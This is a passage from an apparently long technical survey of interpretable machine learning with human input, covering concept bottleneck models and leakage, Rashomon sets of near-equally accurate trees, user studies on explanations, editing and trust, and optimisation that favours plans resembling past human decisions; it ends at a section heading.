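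$$c_j = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \sum_i A_{ij}\,x_i \ge 1, \quad\text{otherwise } 0$$

Here $x_i$ is the count of feature $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the user has linked feature $i$ to concept $j$. A logistic regression then predicts the answer from the concepts. The algorithm builds the lists as follows:

1. The user starts each concept with one feature, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety.
2. For every feature not yet considered, the program calculates how accurate the model would be if the feature joined the concept. It keeps the best few, equal in number to 5% of all features.
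3. Among these it proposes the one that the user is most likely to accept, judging by her answers about features that occur in similar sets of records.
4. If she accepts, the feature joins the list and the program refits the logistic regression. If she rejects it, the list stays as it was.
5. After ten proposals the program moves on to the next concept.

A clinician's rejections are hard constraints. If she rejects adding "other insomnia" to the anxiety concept, the program leaves it out, even though it might improve the predictions. The program needs to rank proposed features by both accuracy and likely acceptance. In a constructed test, ranking by accuracy alone proposed features that belonged to another concept with a similar effect on the answer. Ranking by likely acceptance alone found features closely related to those already on the list but missed other groups that belonged there.

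Lage and Doshi-Velez used two tasks. One was to predict from the words in a restaurant's reviews whether its average rating was good or bad. The other was to predict whether a patient with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of the first antidepressant. Guessing would be right half the time on both. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions, with the accuracy of the concepts in brackets.

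| Method | Restaurants | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts or rejects features | 78.0% (70.7%) | 60.6% (77.8%) |
| User labels whole cases with concepts | 75.3% (61.2%) | 58.1% (59.8%) |
| Topic model guided by the user's choice of features | 81.1% (59.6%) | 61.1% (64.8%) |
| Short logistic regression without concepts | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Neural network | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Random forest | 93.5% | 67.0% |

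Every concept-based method was less accurate than the opaque models. The accept-or-reject method scored 15.5 percentage points below the random forest on restaurants and 6.4 below it on patients, but it beat a logistic regression with about as many weights as there were concepts by 8.4 and 1.8 points. Even the topic model scored 12.4 and 5.9 points below the random forest. It was more accurate than the accept-or-reject method, but its concepts were less sensible, and one combined "creamy" and "texture" with "vegas".

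These comparisons used a simulated user, which accepted every feature that belonged to the correct definition of a concept. The researchers wrote those definitions, with advice from a psychiatrist on the clinical ones. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately real people would answer. Even accurate answers may not be enough, because when the researchers added features at random from the correct restaurant lists, the model never became as accurate as the one their algorithm built. This suggests that some words fit a concept but make the predictions worse.

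### Why accuracy falls

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the causes by comparing several models trained on the same pretrained image features, with the full list of concepts and with a small part of it. The table shows how often each model classified the species correctly.

| Model | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, short list |
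|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 97.6% | 97.6% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| Bottleneck, linear $f$ | 97.6% | 74.2% | 68.6% | 54.6% |
| Bottleneck, neural network as $f$ | 97.5% | 74.5% | 70.4% | 56.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 97.6% | 97.4% | 81.8% | 77.7% |

On the animals, a bottleneck of 85 concepts doesn't reduce accuracy, but one of nine, including "stripes" and "flippers", reduces it by 23 points. A more flexible $f$ recovers almost none of this, so the list of nine must lack information that the picture contains, and the loss is approximation error. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are the normal case, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need.

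The final function can also be too simple. In another test, De Santis and colleagues used pictures of a pendulum whose horizontal position is $10 + 8\sin\theta$. The angle $\theta$ is one of the concepts, so the list of concepts is complete, but a single linear formula was still off by 3.04 on average, compared with 0.14 for an opaque network.

Neither cause fully explains the result for birds with 112 concepts. The usual labels give each species its own pattern of concepts, which would be enough to identify it if $g$ made no mistakes. But $g$ gets about 5% of the concepts wrong, or five per photograph. Rules that require every condition to hold are especially sensitive to these mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking a Sudoku board through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each concept is wrong 1% of the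 time, independently of the others, the program rejects $1 - 0.99^{27} \approx 24\%$ of valid boards. On the full list of bird concepts, a model that De Santis and colleagues restricted to such rules did no better than guessing among the 200 species.

### Side channels and richer concepts

When the list of concepts is incomplete, the usual fix is to give $f$ more information. A side channel adds unnamed features $\psi(x)$ of the input, so the answer becomes $f(\hat c, \psi(x))$. A concept embedding model instead represents each concept by a vector of many numbers, from which it also calculates the score that users see. With nine animal concepts, the embedding model recovers nearly all the lost accuracy.

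It does so by loosening the restriction on the learner. If $\psi$ is unrestricted, $f$ can ignore the concepts, and the search space again contains every function the opaque network could represent. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel prevents clean corrections. The recruiter may set publications to 1, but the side channel, computed from the same CV, still carries the information that there are none.

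Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much of an embedding model's reasoning users can see in its scores. The model named the right species in 76.9% of CUB's bird photographs, but a linear classifier that received only the visible scores was right in 69.7%. When the researchers trained the embedding model on concept labels for each photograph, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A classifier that received the hidden vectors reached 68.6%, so the information missing from the scores was in vectors that users never see.

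The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The embedding model's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so someone reading the scores would miss most of the effect of the blurring.

### Leakage through the scores themselves

A model can have a strict bottleneck and still pass unnamed information through it. In the earlier example of 80 applicants, the company shortlisted exactly those with both publications and experience. If the concept list contains only the doctorate and publications, no function of the true concepts is right on more than 60 of the 80. But a jointly trained $g$ could give a publications score of 0.9 to published applicants with experience, 0.6 to published applicants without it, and 0.1 to everyone else.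 These scores are all on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. If $f$ shortlists everyone above 0.75, it is right on all 80.

This is called leakage, which means that the score carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose the recruiter looks at an applicant with a score of 0.6, sees that he does have publications, and sets the score to 1. Her correction is accurate, but it makes the program shortlist an applicant whom the company would have rejected for lack of experience.

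One way to measure leakage is by surplus accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from the true concepts. In the example it is 25 percentage points. Another measure, which *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses, compares amounts of information:

$$\text{leakage of concept } j \;=\; \frac{\max\{\,0,\; I(\hat c_j; y) - I(c_j; y)\,\}}{H(y)}$$

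$H(y)$ is the entropy of the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of the other. In the example, the answer's entropy is 0.811 bits. Knowing the true concept reduces it by 0.311 bits, and knowing the leaky score reduces it to zero, so the leakage is 0.62. A similar measure shows whether two predicted concepts share more information than the true ones do.

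For real photographs, nobody knows the best possible predictor. As a substitute, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the concepts that an annotator had recorded for each bird picture. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. That figure of 37.5% is only a rough ceiling on accuracy, because the records contain errors and yes-or-no labels omit details such as the exact shade of a wing. Still, the difference is too large to attribute to the named concepts without further evidence.

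Much of the surplus seems to come from the training labels. Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy records with a majority vote for each species, so every crow counts as having black wings even if its wings are out of view. These labels agree with the individual records on about 82% of picture-and-concept pairs. Koh and colleagues reported a concept accuracy near 97%, which therefore suggests that the model often recognises the species and then fills in its typical attributes.

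Saralajew and colleagues tested this by forcing each score to depend on a small patch of the picture. The accuracy of a linear classifier using the scores fell from 72% to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and to 16% with patches of 9 pixels. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% with the larger patches and 76.2% with the smaller ones. Joint training with the 33-pixel patches raised the classifier's accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%. With species-level labels, even local scores for wings and tails came mostly from the head, which is the best clue to the species.

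Rounding every score to yes or no, as in the hard bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses, would remove the leak in the recruiting example but does not remove every leak. A pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify a species, and in the embedding model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on species-level labels, rounding lowered the accuracy recoverable from the scores only from 69.7% to 69.5%.

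### Whether to remove all leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as benign. If the concept list is incomplete, a model without any leakage must be inaccurate, whereas a leaky one can be accurate and still respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that training should also minimise the model's error when all its concepts are set to their true values. One objection is that users can no longer reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list prevents a full explanation in any case. This reply is less convincing for a user who wants to follow one particular prediction, because a strict bottleneck's answers, though worse when a concept is missing, follow from the scores she can see.

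It is also unclear how much accuracy a model must give up to leak less. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the information that passes from the input to the concepts. It reports less leakage, even with many concepts removed, and higher accuracy than existing methods.

For models meant to help an expert decide, Skirzyński and colleagues propose a direct test. They let a user correct a limited number of concepts, then subtract an opaque model's accuracy from the model's resulting accuracy. The standard data make this difficult. Of the 123 papers they surveyed, 72 used the bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. Correcting a concept in these photographs also has no clear practical purpose. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore generate artificial tasks with known rules.

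### Choosing which operators a formula may use

Users can restrict the final function as well as the concepts. In the method of De Santis and colleagues, $f$ is a small set of formulas, and a selector network selects one for each input. The user lists the operators that the formulas may contain. The program first trains the concept predictor, the selector and one temporary neural network for each formula. For each temporary network, it then searches for a formula that reproduces that network's part of the task using only the permitted operators, and adjusts the constants. If a user knows different mathematics, the program can repeat the search with different operators without retraining the rest.

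De Santis and colleagues simulated three such users on the pendulum pictures and on arithmetic word problems, where the concepts are the numbers in the text. The table gives the average error and, in brackets, the total number of symbols in the formulas.

| Permitted operators | Pendulum | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| $+$, $-$ | 3.80 (3) | 2.73 (4) |
| $+$, $-$, $\times$ | 2.12 (19) | 1.29 (24) |
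| Also sine, exponential, roots and others | 0.46 (6) | 1.36 (24) |
| Neural networks in place of formulas | 0.46 (706) | 1.05 (3,592) |

For the pendulum, a user who excludes the sine function gets a formula that is three times as long and has more than four times the error. The formula is probably also harder to read, unless the user doesn't know the sine function. For the word problems, the extra operators don't help because the answers need only the first three.

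In separate runs, De Santis and colleagues varied the number of formulas. The table compares linear formulas with ones that could use every operator, and the number of symbols is again in brackets.

| Formulas | Pendulum, linear | Pendulum, all operators | Word problems, linear | Word problems, all operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 (8) | 0.33 (13) | 5.43 (11) | 5.12 (4) |
| 2 | 1.74 (16) | 0.26 (6) | 4.15 (22) | 3.57 (10) |
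| 3 | 1.15 (24) | 0.35 (11) | 2.98 (33) | 2.03 (19) |
| 4 | 0.91 (32) | 0.27 (6) | 2.64 (44) | 1.40 (24) |
| 5 | 0.72 (40) | 0.36 (9) | 2.49 (55) | 1.53 (25) |

The opaque network's error was 0.14 on the pendulum and 0.79 on the word problems. Several linear formulas can approximate the sine curve piece by piece, but five of them still do worse than one formula with a sine. The word problems follow four templates, such as one number times the sum of two others, and adding a fifth formula doesn't improve the results. Symbol counts this low are possible only for small tasks. The linear bottleneck for all 112 bird concepts contains about 67,000 symbols, or more than 300 for each species.

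The selector is also a side channel. With nine animal concepts, adding a second linear formula raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%, whereas replacing the single formula with a neural network had raised it only to 74.5%. The extra information must therefore come mainly from the selector, which takes the picture as input. This channel is narrower than an unrestricted $\psi(x)$, because a choice among $M$ formulas carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits. But De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is opaque, so a zoologist could read both formulas for a species and still not know why the program applied one of them to a given photograph.

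## Finding out which accurate models people understand

A program can easily count the symbols in a formula, the depth of a tree or the number of features in a score, so designers often use such counts to measure explainability. But these counts are only proxies for what a person can do with a model. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) cites a medical case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

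Proxies can also conflict. A tree that tests years of experience four times in a row uses one feature but has long paths. A tree that tests publications, and then either experience or references, has short paths but uses three features. Neither the number of features nor the path length shows which tree a recruiter would find easier to follow.

Choosing a readable type of model doesn't guarantee that people will understand it either. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, describe a decision tree that learns whether a point lies above the line $y = x$. Each split compares one coordinate with a fixed number, so the tree can only approximate the sloping line with a staircase. If the points are spread evenly over a square, a tree with $L$ leaves gets at least $1/(2L)$ of them wrong, so reducing the error to 1% takes at least 50 leaves. Anyone can trace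 a point's path through this tree, but Sheh and Monteath consider its rules as uninformative to a human as the weights of a neural network.

The same thing happens if a company shortlists applicants who have more years of experience than the post requires. A tree that receives the two numbers separately needs the staircase of splits, but one split is enough if somebody adds their difference as a feature.

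### Clear models and the mistakes people miss

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of preregistered, randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw models that behaved identically but had few or many input features, and the display either showed how the model worked or presented it as a black box. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore had to come from what they saw.

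Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped. Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, which the researchers suggest may be due to information overload.

A short, transparent model can thus pass one test of explainability and fail another. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a program's errors case by case needs to measure how well they do that, rather than how well they predict the program's output. The result doesn't mean that hospitals should hide their models, because the doctors who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data were inspecting the model itself, which is a different task from judging its predictions one at a time.

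### Rules that helped learners and rules that harmed them

A person might also understand a model well enough to do its task without the model's help. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, 2020) tested whether people play a game better after studying rules that a program had learned. They first used noughts and crosses with three groups of participants and found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already knew the game. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players win by controlling all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. The winning lines match those of noughts and crosses exactly.

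Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five of which they could win in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised on nine positions and learned the right answer to each. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. Under the rule for winning in two moves, the player makes a move that creates two pairs, only one of which the opponent can block, and leaves the opponent with no pairs. Under the rule for winning in three, the player makes a move that creates exactly one pair and leads, after the opponent's reply, to a position that the player can win in two.

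Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the results of the 58 whose first scores were near the average, 29 in each group. In positions winnable in two moves, the group with explanations did better on the final test than the group without (p = 0.028). In positions winnable in one move, the explanations made no clear difference. In positions winnable in three, they made people do worse (p = 0.005), although the rule was correct and the two groups had started with similar scores. A comparison of students, with seven in one group and two in the other, was inconclusive.

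Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions for a rule to help. The first limits how many possible rules a learner has to search through. If a rule has $n$ clauses, each built from one of $m$ templates with at most $j$ conditions, and $p$ basic concepts are available, the number of possible rules is

$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

In the Island Game, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, and put it at two clauses for the people recruited online and four for the students. Two clauses allow 1,024 possible rules, and four allow about a million. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses, which allow about 34 billion. People who learn only part of such a rule may play worse than if they had worked out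 their own approach.

The second condition is that applying the rule takes less effort than solving the problem directly. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by adding up the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. By this count, the rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because the player still has to look for the winning cell. Counting pairs saves effort in the two-move positions, because the player no longer has to imagine each reply.

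The experiment illustrates this account more than it tests it, because the limits of two and four clauses come from the same participants. The three-move positions also differ from the others in more than rule length. Still, the harm is a reason not to assume that a correct explanation in plain language is at worst useless.

### Letting people's responses direct the search

If no proxy is reliable, a learner could instead ask people which models they understand. Testing every candidate on people would be far too expensive, so Lage and colleagues designed a search that needs few tests. It looks for the model $M$ that maximises

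$$p(X \mid M)\,p(M), \qquad p(M) \;\propto\; \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; T_{\max}-\bar T(x_n,M)\big)$$

The first factor measures how well $M$ fits the data $X$. The second is a prior, which in Bayesian statistics expresses a preference among models before the data come in. Usually a designer writes the prior as a formula, for instance one that favours few features. Here it comes from people. $\bar T(x_n,M)$ is the average time they take to work out what $M$ would answer for case $x_n$, and $T_{\max}$ is a limit that excludes extreme times. A model that people can simulate quickly gets a high prior. The search has five steps:

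1. The program trains several hundred models with randomly varied settings and keeps those above an accuracy cut-off. It treats the remaining models as equally accurate, so only the prior distinguishes them.
2. Participants see one of these models and predict its answers for eight cases, while the program records their times.
3. The program estimates the times for untested models from those for similar ones, and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Two trees count as similar if they give similar importance to each feature.
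4. It next tests the model with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty. A model with an estimate of 20 seconds and an uncertainty of 8 scores 12, so it comes before one with 15 and 1, which scores 14. The program thus also tries unfamiliar models that might turn out to be easy.
5. After ten rounds, it returns the best model found.

Lage and colleagues set the accuracy cut-offs a little below the best accuracy so that the collection would contain distinct models. For predicting whether a mushroom is edible, the cut-off was 95%, and the best trees reached 100%. For predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the cut-off was 80%, and the best trees reached 83%.

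The participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data. Their average response times fell during the search and became comparable to those for the best models the proxies had selected. Practice can't easily explain the fall, because when one person took the same quiz ten times, the average time dropped by only about two seconds, much less than the differences between models.

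The search had no access to the proxies, but the models it selected scored well on some of them. For the mushrooms, it selected a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and for the census data, one with the fewest features. This suggests that no single proxy suits every task. However, with so few participants, the differences were not statistically significant, and the search was run with people only once per dataset.

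Lage and colleagues also ran simulations in which one proxy stood in for true human understanding. Optimising a different proxy could rank the best model very low, and measuring the right quantity on a small sample of cases could work better than measuring the wrong one exactly. This favours even small user studies over elaborate formulas, provided the studies measure the right thing.

Response time may be the wrong measure to optimize for some uses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that models which are easier to predict did not help people catch errors, so a search for models that users can predict quickly could select one whose mistakes they overlook. The method would also work with a score for how well users detect errors, but Lage and colleagues did not try one.

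Lage and colleagues also had difficulty using a larger group. In a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 33 people took an average of 31.6 seconds per question with one tree, and 24 others took 30.9 seconds with a tree that had longer paths. Response times varied too much between people to tell the trees apart, and a full search with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000. They recommend testing the people who will actually use the model, who are likely to be more patient and to know the task better.

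### Choosing among models that are almost equally accurate

The models that pass an accuracy cut-off are a sample from a Rashomon set. The name refers to Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $\hat L(h)$ is the loss of model $h$ on the available data, and $\hat h$ is the model with the lowest loss in the class $\mathcal H$, the Rashomon set for a margin $\varepsilon$ is

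$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon = \{\, h \in \mathcal H : \hat L(h) \le \hat L(\hat h) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Whichever member the user picks, the loss on these data rises by at most $\varepsilon$. A hard constraint imposed before training does not guarantee this. For example, forcing the doctorate split lost 20 of 80 correct decisions.

The cap is looser for new cases. Suppose the loss is the share of errors, and the training error of every rule in the class lies within $\gamma$ of its risk. Then the chosen rule's risk exceeds the best rule's by at most $\varepsilon + 2\gamma$. For the class of a million shortlisting rules, with 5,000 decisions, $2\gamma$ is 0.084, so a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ gives a cap of 0.104.

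This limit covers every rule at once, so the recruiter can look through the whole set and choose based on what she sees. She avoids the problem of picking restrictions after seeing the data, but she has to accept the wider bound for the full class. If future applicants differ from past ones, the limit no longer holds.

### How to list every good tree

Training models with random settings may miss the one a user would like. For sparse decision trees, the TreeFARMS algorithm (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) lists the entire Rashomon set. A tree's loss is the share of training examples it misclassifies plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. The algorithm first finds the lowest possible loss, then adds the margin to get the highest loss a tree in the set may have.

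It then considers every yes-or-no question as the first split. For each of the two groups that a split creates, it calculates a minimum loss that will remain however the group is split further. For example, if two applicants have identical records but the company shortlisted only one, every tree gets at least one of them wrong. If the two minimum losses add up to more than the budget, the algorithm discards the split and all the trees that begin with it. Otherwise it treats each group in the same way, as a smaller problem with a smaller budget. Different sequences of questions often lead to the same group, so it stores and reuses the results.

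The company shortlisted exactly those of its 80 past applicants who had both publications and experience. This example gives a set of trees small enough to count by hand. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best trees have three leaves, no errors and a loss of 0.03. The table counts all trees that don't repeat a question on any path.

| Margin | Trees in the Rashomon set | Trees with the doctorate at the root |
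|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 62 | 4 |

All 62 trees make the same decision about every applicant. They differ only in the order of their questions and in splits that don't affect the decision, so the number of trees can greatly overstate how much choice the user has.

Because the margin applies to the error rate plus the leaf penalty, a tree with fewer leaves than the best one may exceed the best tree's error rate by more than the margin. If the best tree has eight leaves and another has four, a penalty of 0.01 per leaf allows the smaller tree's error rate to be higher by up to the margin plus 0.04.

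On real data, a set can contain thousands of trees, too many to read one by one. TimberTrek, an interactive tool from 2022, groups them by their questions. A recruiter can start with trees whose first questions she finds sensible, open and compare them, and save the ones that agree with what she knows. She sees which accurate models exist before she states her preferences, which reverses the usual order of feedback.

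The size of a Rashomon set depends partly on noise. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue that noisier data lead to a larger Rashomon ratio, the share of models in the class that belong to the set. The shortlisting example shows one reason if we count rules instead of trees. If the company always treats applicants with identical records alike, reversing the decision for one of the eight equally common kinds of applicant adds 12.5 percentage points of error. With a margin of 5 points, the set contains only one of the 256 rules. If the company makes the more common decision for only 60% of each kind, a reversal adds just 2.5 points. The set then includes every rule that reverses the decision for up to two kinds, for a total of 37 rules.

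A large set of accurate models is more likely to contain a simple one, which is part of Cynthia Rudin's argument that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. But the noise that enlarges the set also makes even its best model less accurate.

### When the set offers too little choice, or too much

The set may contain no model that the user accepts. In the example without noise, the recruiter can have the doctorate at the root with a margin of 0.03. If she wants the doctorate to affect somebody's outcome, the margin has to be at least 0.135, because any such rule misclassifies ten of the 80 applicants and needs a fourth leaf. She at least learns how large a margin her request needs, which she wouldn't learn from a solver that only reports "no tree". A larger margin doesn't help if the model class is unsuitable, as small trees are for the sloping line.

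A set with many different rules raises a fairness problem, because models with nearly equal accuracy can treat the same person differently. For each kind of applicant in the noisy example, 8 of the 37 rules reverse the best rule's decision. So a recruiter who picks the rule she finds easiest to read is also choosing who gets an interview.

Two models that answer yes or no can disagree on as many cases as their combined number of errors. Two census models at the 80% cut-off could disagree about up to 40% of people, although in practice they may share most of their errors. Similar accuracy doesn't explain to a rejected applicant why the company used one model and not another. An organisation could list the people on whom the models in the set disagree and have somebody examine those cases separately.

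### How editing an explanation changes understanding

The people in these studies chose among finished models or responded to them. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead let people rewrite a model's rules, then tested whether they could predict its decisions. The 43 participants were all from one university. One group could only read a decision tree that summarised a neural network, a second could edit the tree by hand, and a third could also ask a program to improve their edits. The program turned the edited rules back into a network.

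Each participant did prediction tasks on income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers gave them a guideline rule from one part of the data and trained the original model on another part, so that the model conflicted with what participants had learned. For 20 cases per task, participants predicted the model's answer first without its explanation and then with it. The table shows how often they were right.

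| Task | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, without explanation | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income, with explanation | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices, without explanation | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices, with explanation | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease, without explanation | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, with explanation | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

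People who edited the rules predicted the model's output much better, even when they couldn't see the explanation. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The researchers attribute this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves.

But the groups predicted different models. Editing brought the model closer to the participants' own reasoning, while the readers had to predict one that contradicted the guideline rule. Some of the editors' advantage therefore comes from the change in the model rather than from better understanding. Separating the two effects would require testing whether people who had edited a model could predict the unedited one.

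The edits also made the model less accurate on the data it was originally trained for. Its accuracy was 78.9% in the read-only group, 59.8% after editing by hand and 69.9% after editing with help. On data like those behind the guideline rule, the unedited model was the least accurate, at 49.5%, compared with 71.4% after editing by hand and 75.7% with help, although the overall effect of the type of explanation was not statistically significant. Whether the edits improved the model therefore depends on where it will be used, which the researchers had settled in advance by treating the guideline data as the target.

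In an earlier study with 14 people, most participants preferred rules that reflected their own logic, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. They often struggled to choose thresholds, such as the blood pressure at which a patient counts as at risk. The program supplied these thresholds and could also rearrange the tree. Its help cut average editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes, and participants accepted about 90% of its changes. However, one person was confused when the program swapped the order of age and cholesterol in his rule.

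### How giving feedback changes trust

*Editable XAI* doesn't measure trust separately. A few participants said in interviews that they trusted the model because its predictions matched their own, which is a poor reason if their own predictions are wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) studies trust and perceived accuracy directly. In its three experiments, the system never learned from the feedback and its accuracy stayed at 80%, so any change in people's opinions had to come from using the system and giving feedback.

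In the first experiment, 107 people checked a program that drew boxes around faces in photographs. In half of the conditions, they only said whether the result was right, while in the others they also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Some participants believed the system was updating between rounds, but this belief made no significant difference. Participants who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed than those who gave only yes-or-no answers. Overall, participants rated its accuracy lower in the third round than in the first.

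The paper's abstract reports that giving feedback lowered trust in this setting. An earlier study by the same researchers found this effect, but the expanded experiment found no significant difference between the types of feedback in trust ratings or estimated accuracy. The evidence that correcting errors damages trust is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests.

The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, used a program that classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that most influenced each classification. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the answer and rated the words, and some also chose a better list of words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or how relevant the words seemed. This time, participants in every group believed that the program was becoming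 more accurate.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises from how subjective the feedback was. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting boxes draws attention to the system's failures. There is no single right list of five words, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own view. They acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity on its own. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as that the list of words explained the system's answer and the box around a face did not.

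These results are compatible with the LIMEADE study, in which most users trusted the paper recommender more when it accepted their advice. Those users chose when to give advice about their own preferences, and the system acted on it, whereas participants in the three experiments had to respond to every item and their responses didn't change the system. A change in trust doesn't show, in either setting, that people judged the system more accurately. Participants thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, but the accuracy of both stayed at 80%.

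## Keeping plans and moves close to past human decisions

People who cannot say which features or rules a program should use often have a record of their past decisions. A courier firm keeps its drivers' routes, and chess websites keep millions of games. A program can search for solutions that stay close to such a record, usually under a soft constraint. This feedback takes little extra effort, but the record contains people's habits and mistakes as well as their knowledge, and it leaves out anything they have never tried.

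### Plans that resemble earlier plans

Optimisation software searches for the best plan that meets given conditions, such as the fastest route or the cheapest staff rota. Even if specialists can prove that a plan is optimal, the proof is of little use to a factory worker who asks why she has an unpopular shift. In *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023) call a plan explainable if it resembles plans that people used in similar situations. A planner can then justify it by pointing to those cases.

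Their method tries to make two quantities small at once. One is the ordinary cost $f(x)$ of a solution $x$, such as its travel time. The other is its distance from past solutions:

$$E(x) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, d(x, x^i), \qquad w_i = \frac{q_i}{1+\beta\,\delta_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of past situations most like the present one, and $x^i$ is the solution that people used in situation $i$. The distance $d$ compares solutions by features that people easily understand, such as which bridges a route crosses. $\delta_i$ measures how much situation $i$ differs from the present one, and a larger $\beta$ gives less similar situations less weight. The confidence $q_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and a negative value steers the program away from a past decision that turned out badly. Usually no solution minimises both $f(x)$ and $E(x)$, so the program minimises $\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)E(x)$, where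 a smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to resemblance to past decisions.

Suppose a courier can cross a river by three bridges. On the five most similar mornings, drivers took the middle bridge four times and the north bridge once. Each morning has a weight of 1, and $d$ counts the bridges that one route uses and the other does not, so two routes over different bridges are 2 apart. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are:

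| Route | Minutes today | Distance from past routes ($E$) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North bridge | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Middle bridge | 21 | 2 | 11.5 |
| South bridge | 26 | 10 | 18 |

The program chooses the middle bridge, which adds one minute to the courier's trip. If an accident lengthens the middle route to 35 minutes, its score becomes 18.5 and the program switches to the north bridge. A hard constraint to use the most popular bridge would still send the courier into the traffic jam.

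### When resemblance makes the search harder

In the bridge example, the past routes only change how much each bridge adds to the combined score. Crossing the middle bridge lowers the score by 1.5, because four past routes used it and one did not. The north bridge raises the score by 1.5 and the south bridge by 2.5. The remaining 2.5 points are the same for every route. Aigner and colleagues prove that this conversion works whenever the features record which of a set of important elements a solution contains. An algorithm that quickly solves the original problem for any weights on its elements, including negative ones, can then also quickly solve the explainable version. This covers finding shortest paths in one-way networks without loops and connecting all the points of a network with the least total weight.

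Most road networks contain loops. If the reward for crossing a popular bridge exceeds the time it takes, a route could keep improving its score by looping back and crossing again. Forbidding repeated visits to the same junction prevents this but makes the problem NP-hard, even with one past route and one important road. This means no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. A fast algorithm exists if routes may revisit junctions and the number of important roads is fixed.

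A total, such as weight, can make a plan easier to describe. But it can also make it much harder to find the plan closest to a past one, even when every plan is equally good. Suppose a traveller's last suitcase weighed ten kilograms and the program has to match that weight as closely as possible. To find out whether an exact match exists, it has to determine whether any set of items weighs ten kilograms in total. This is as hard as deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem.

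### The cost on two road networks

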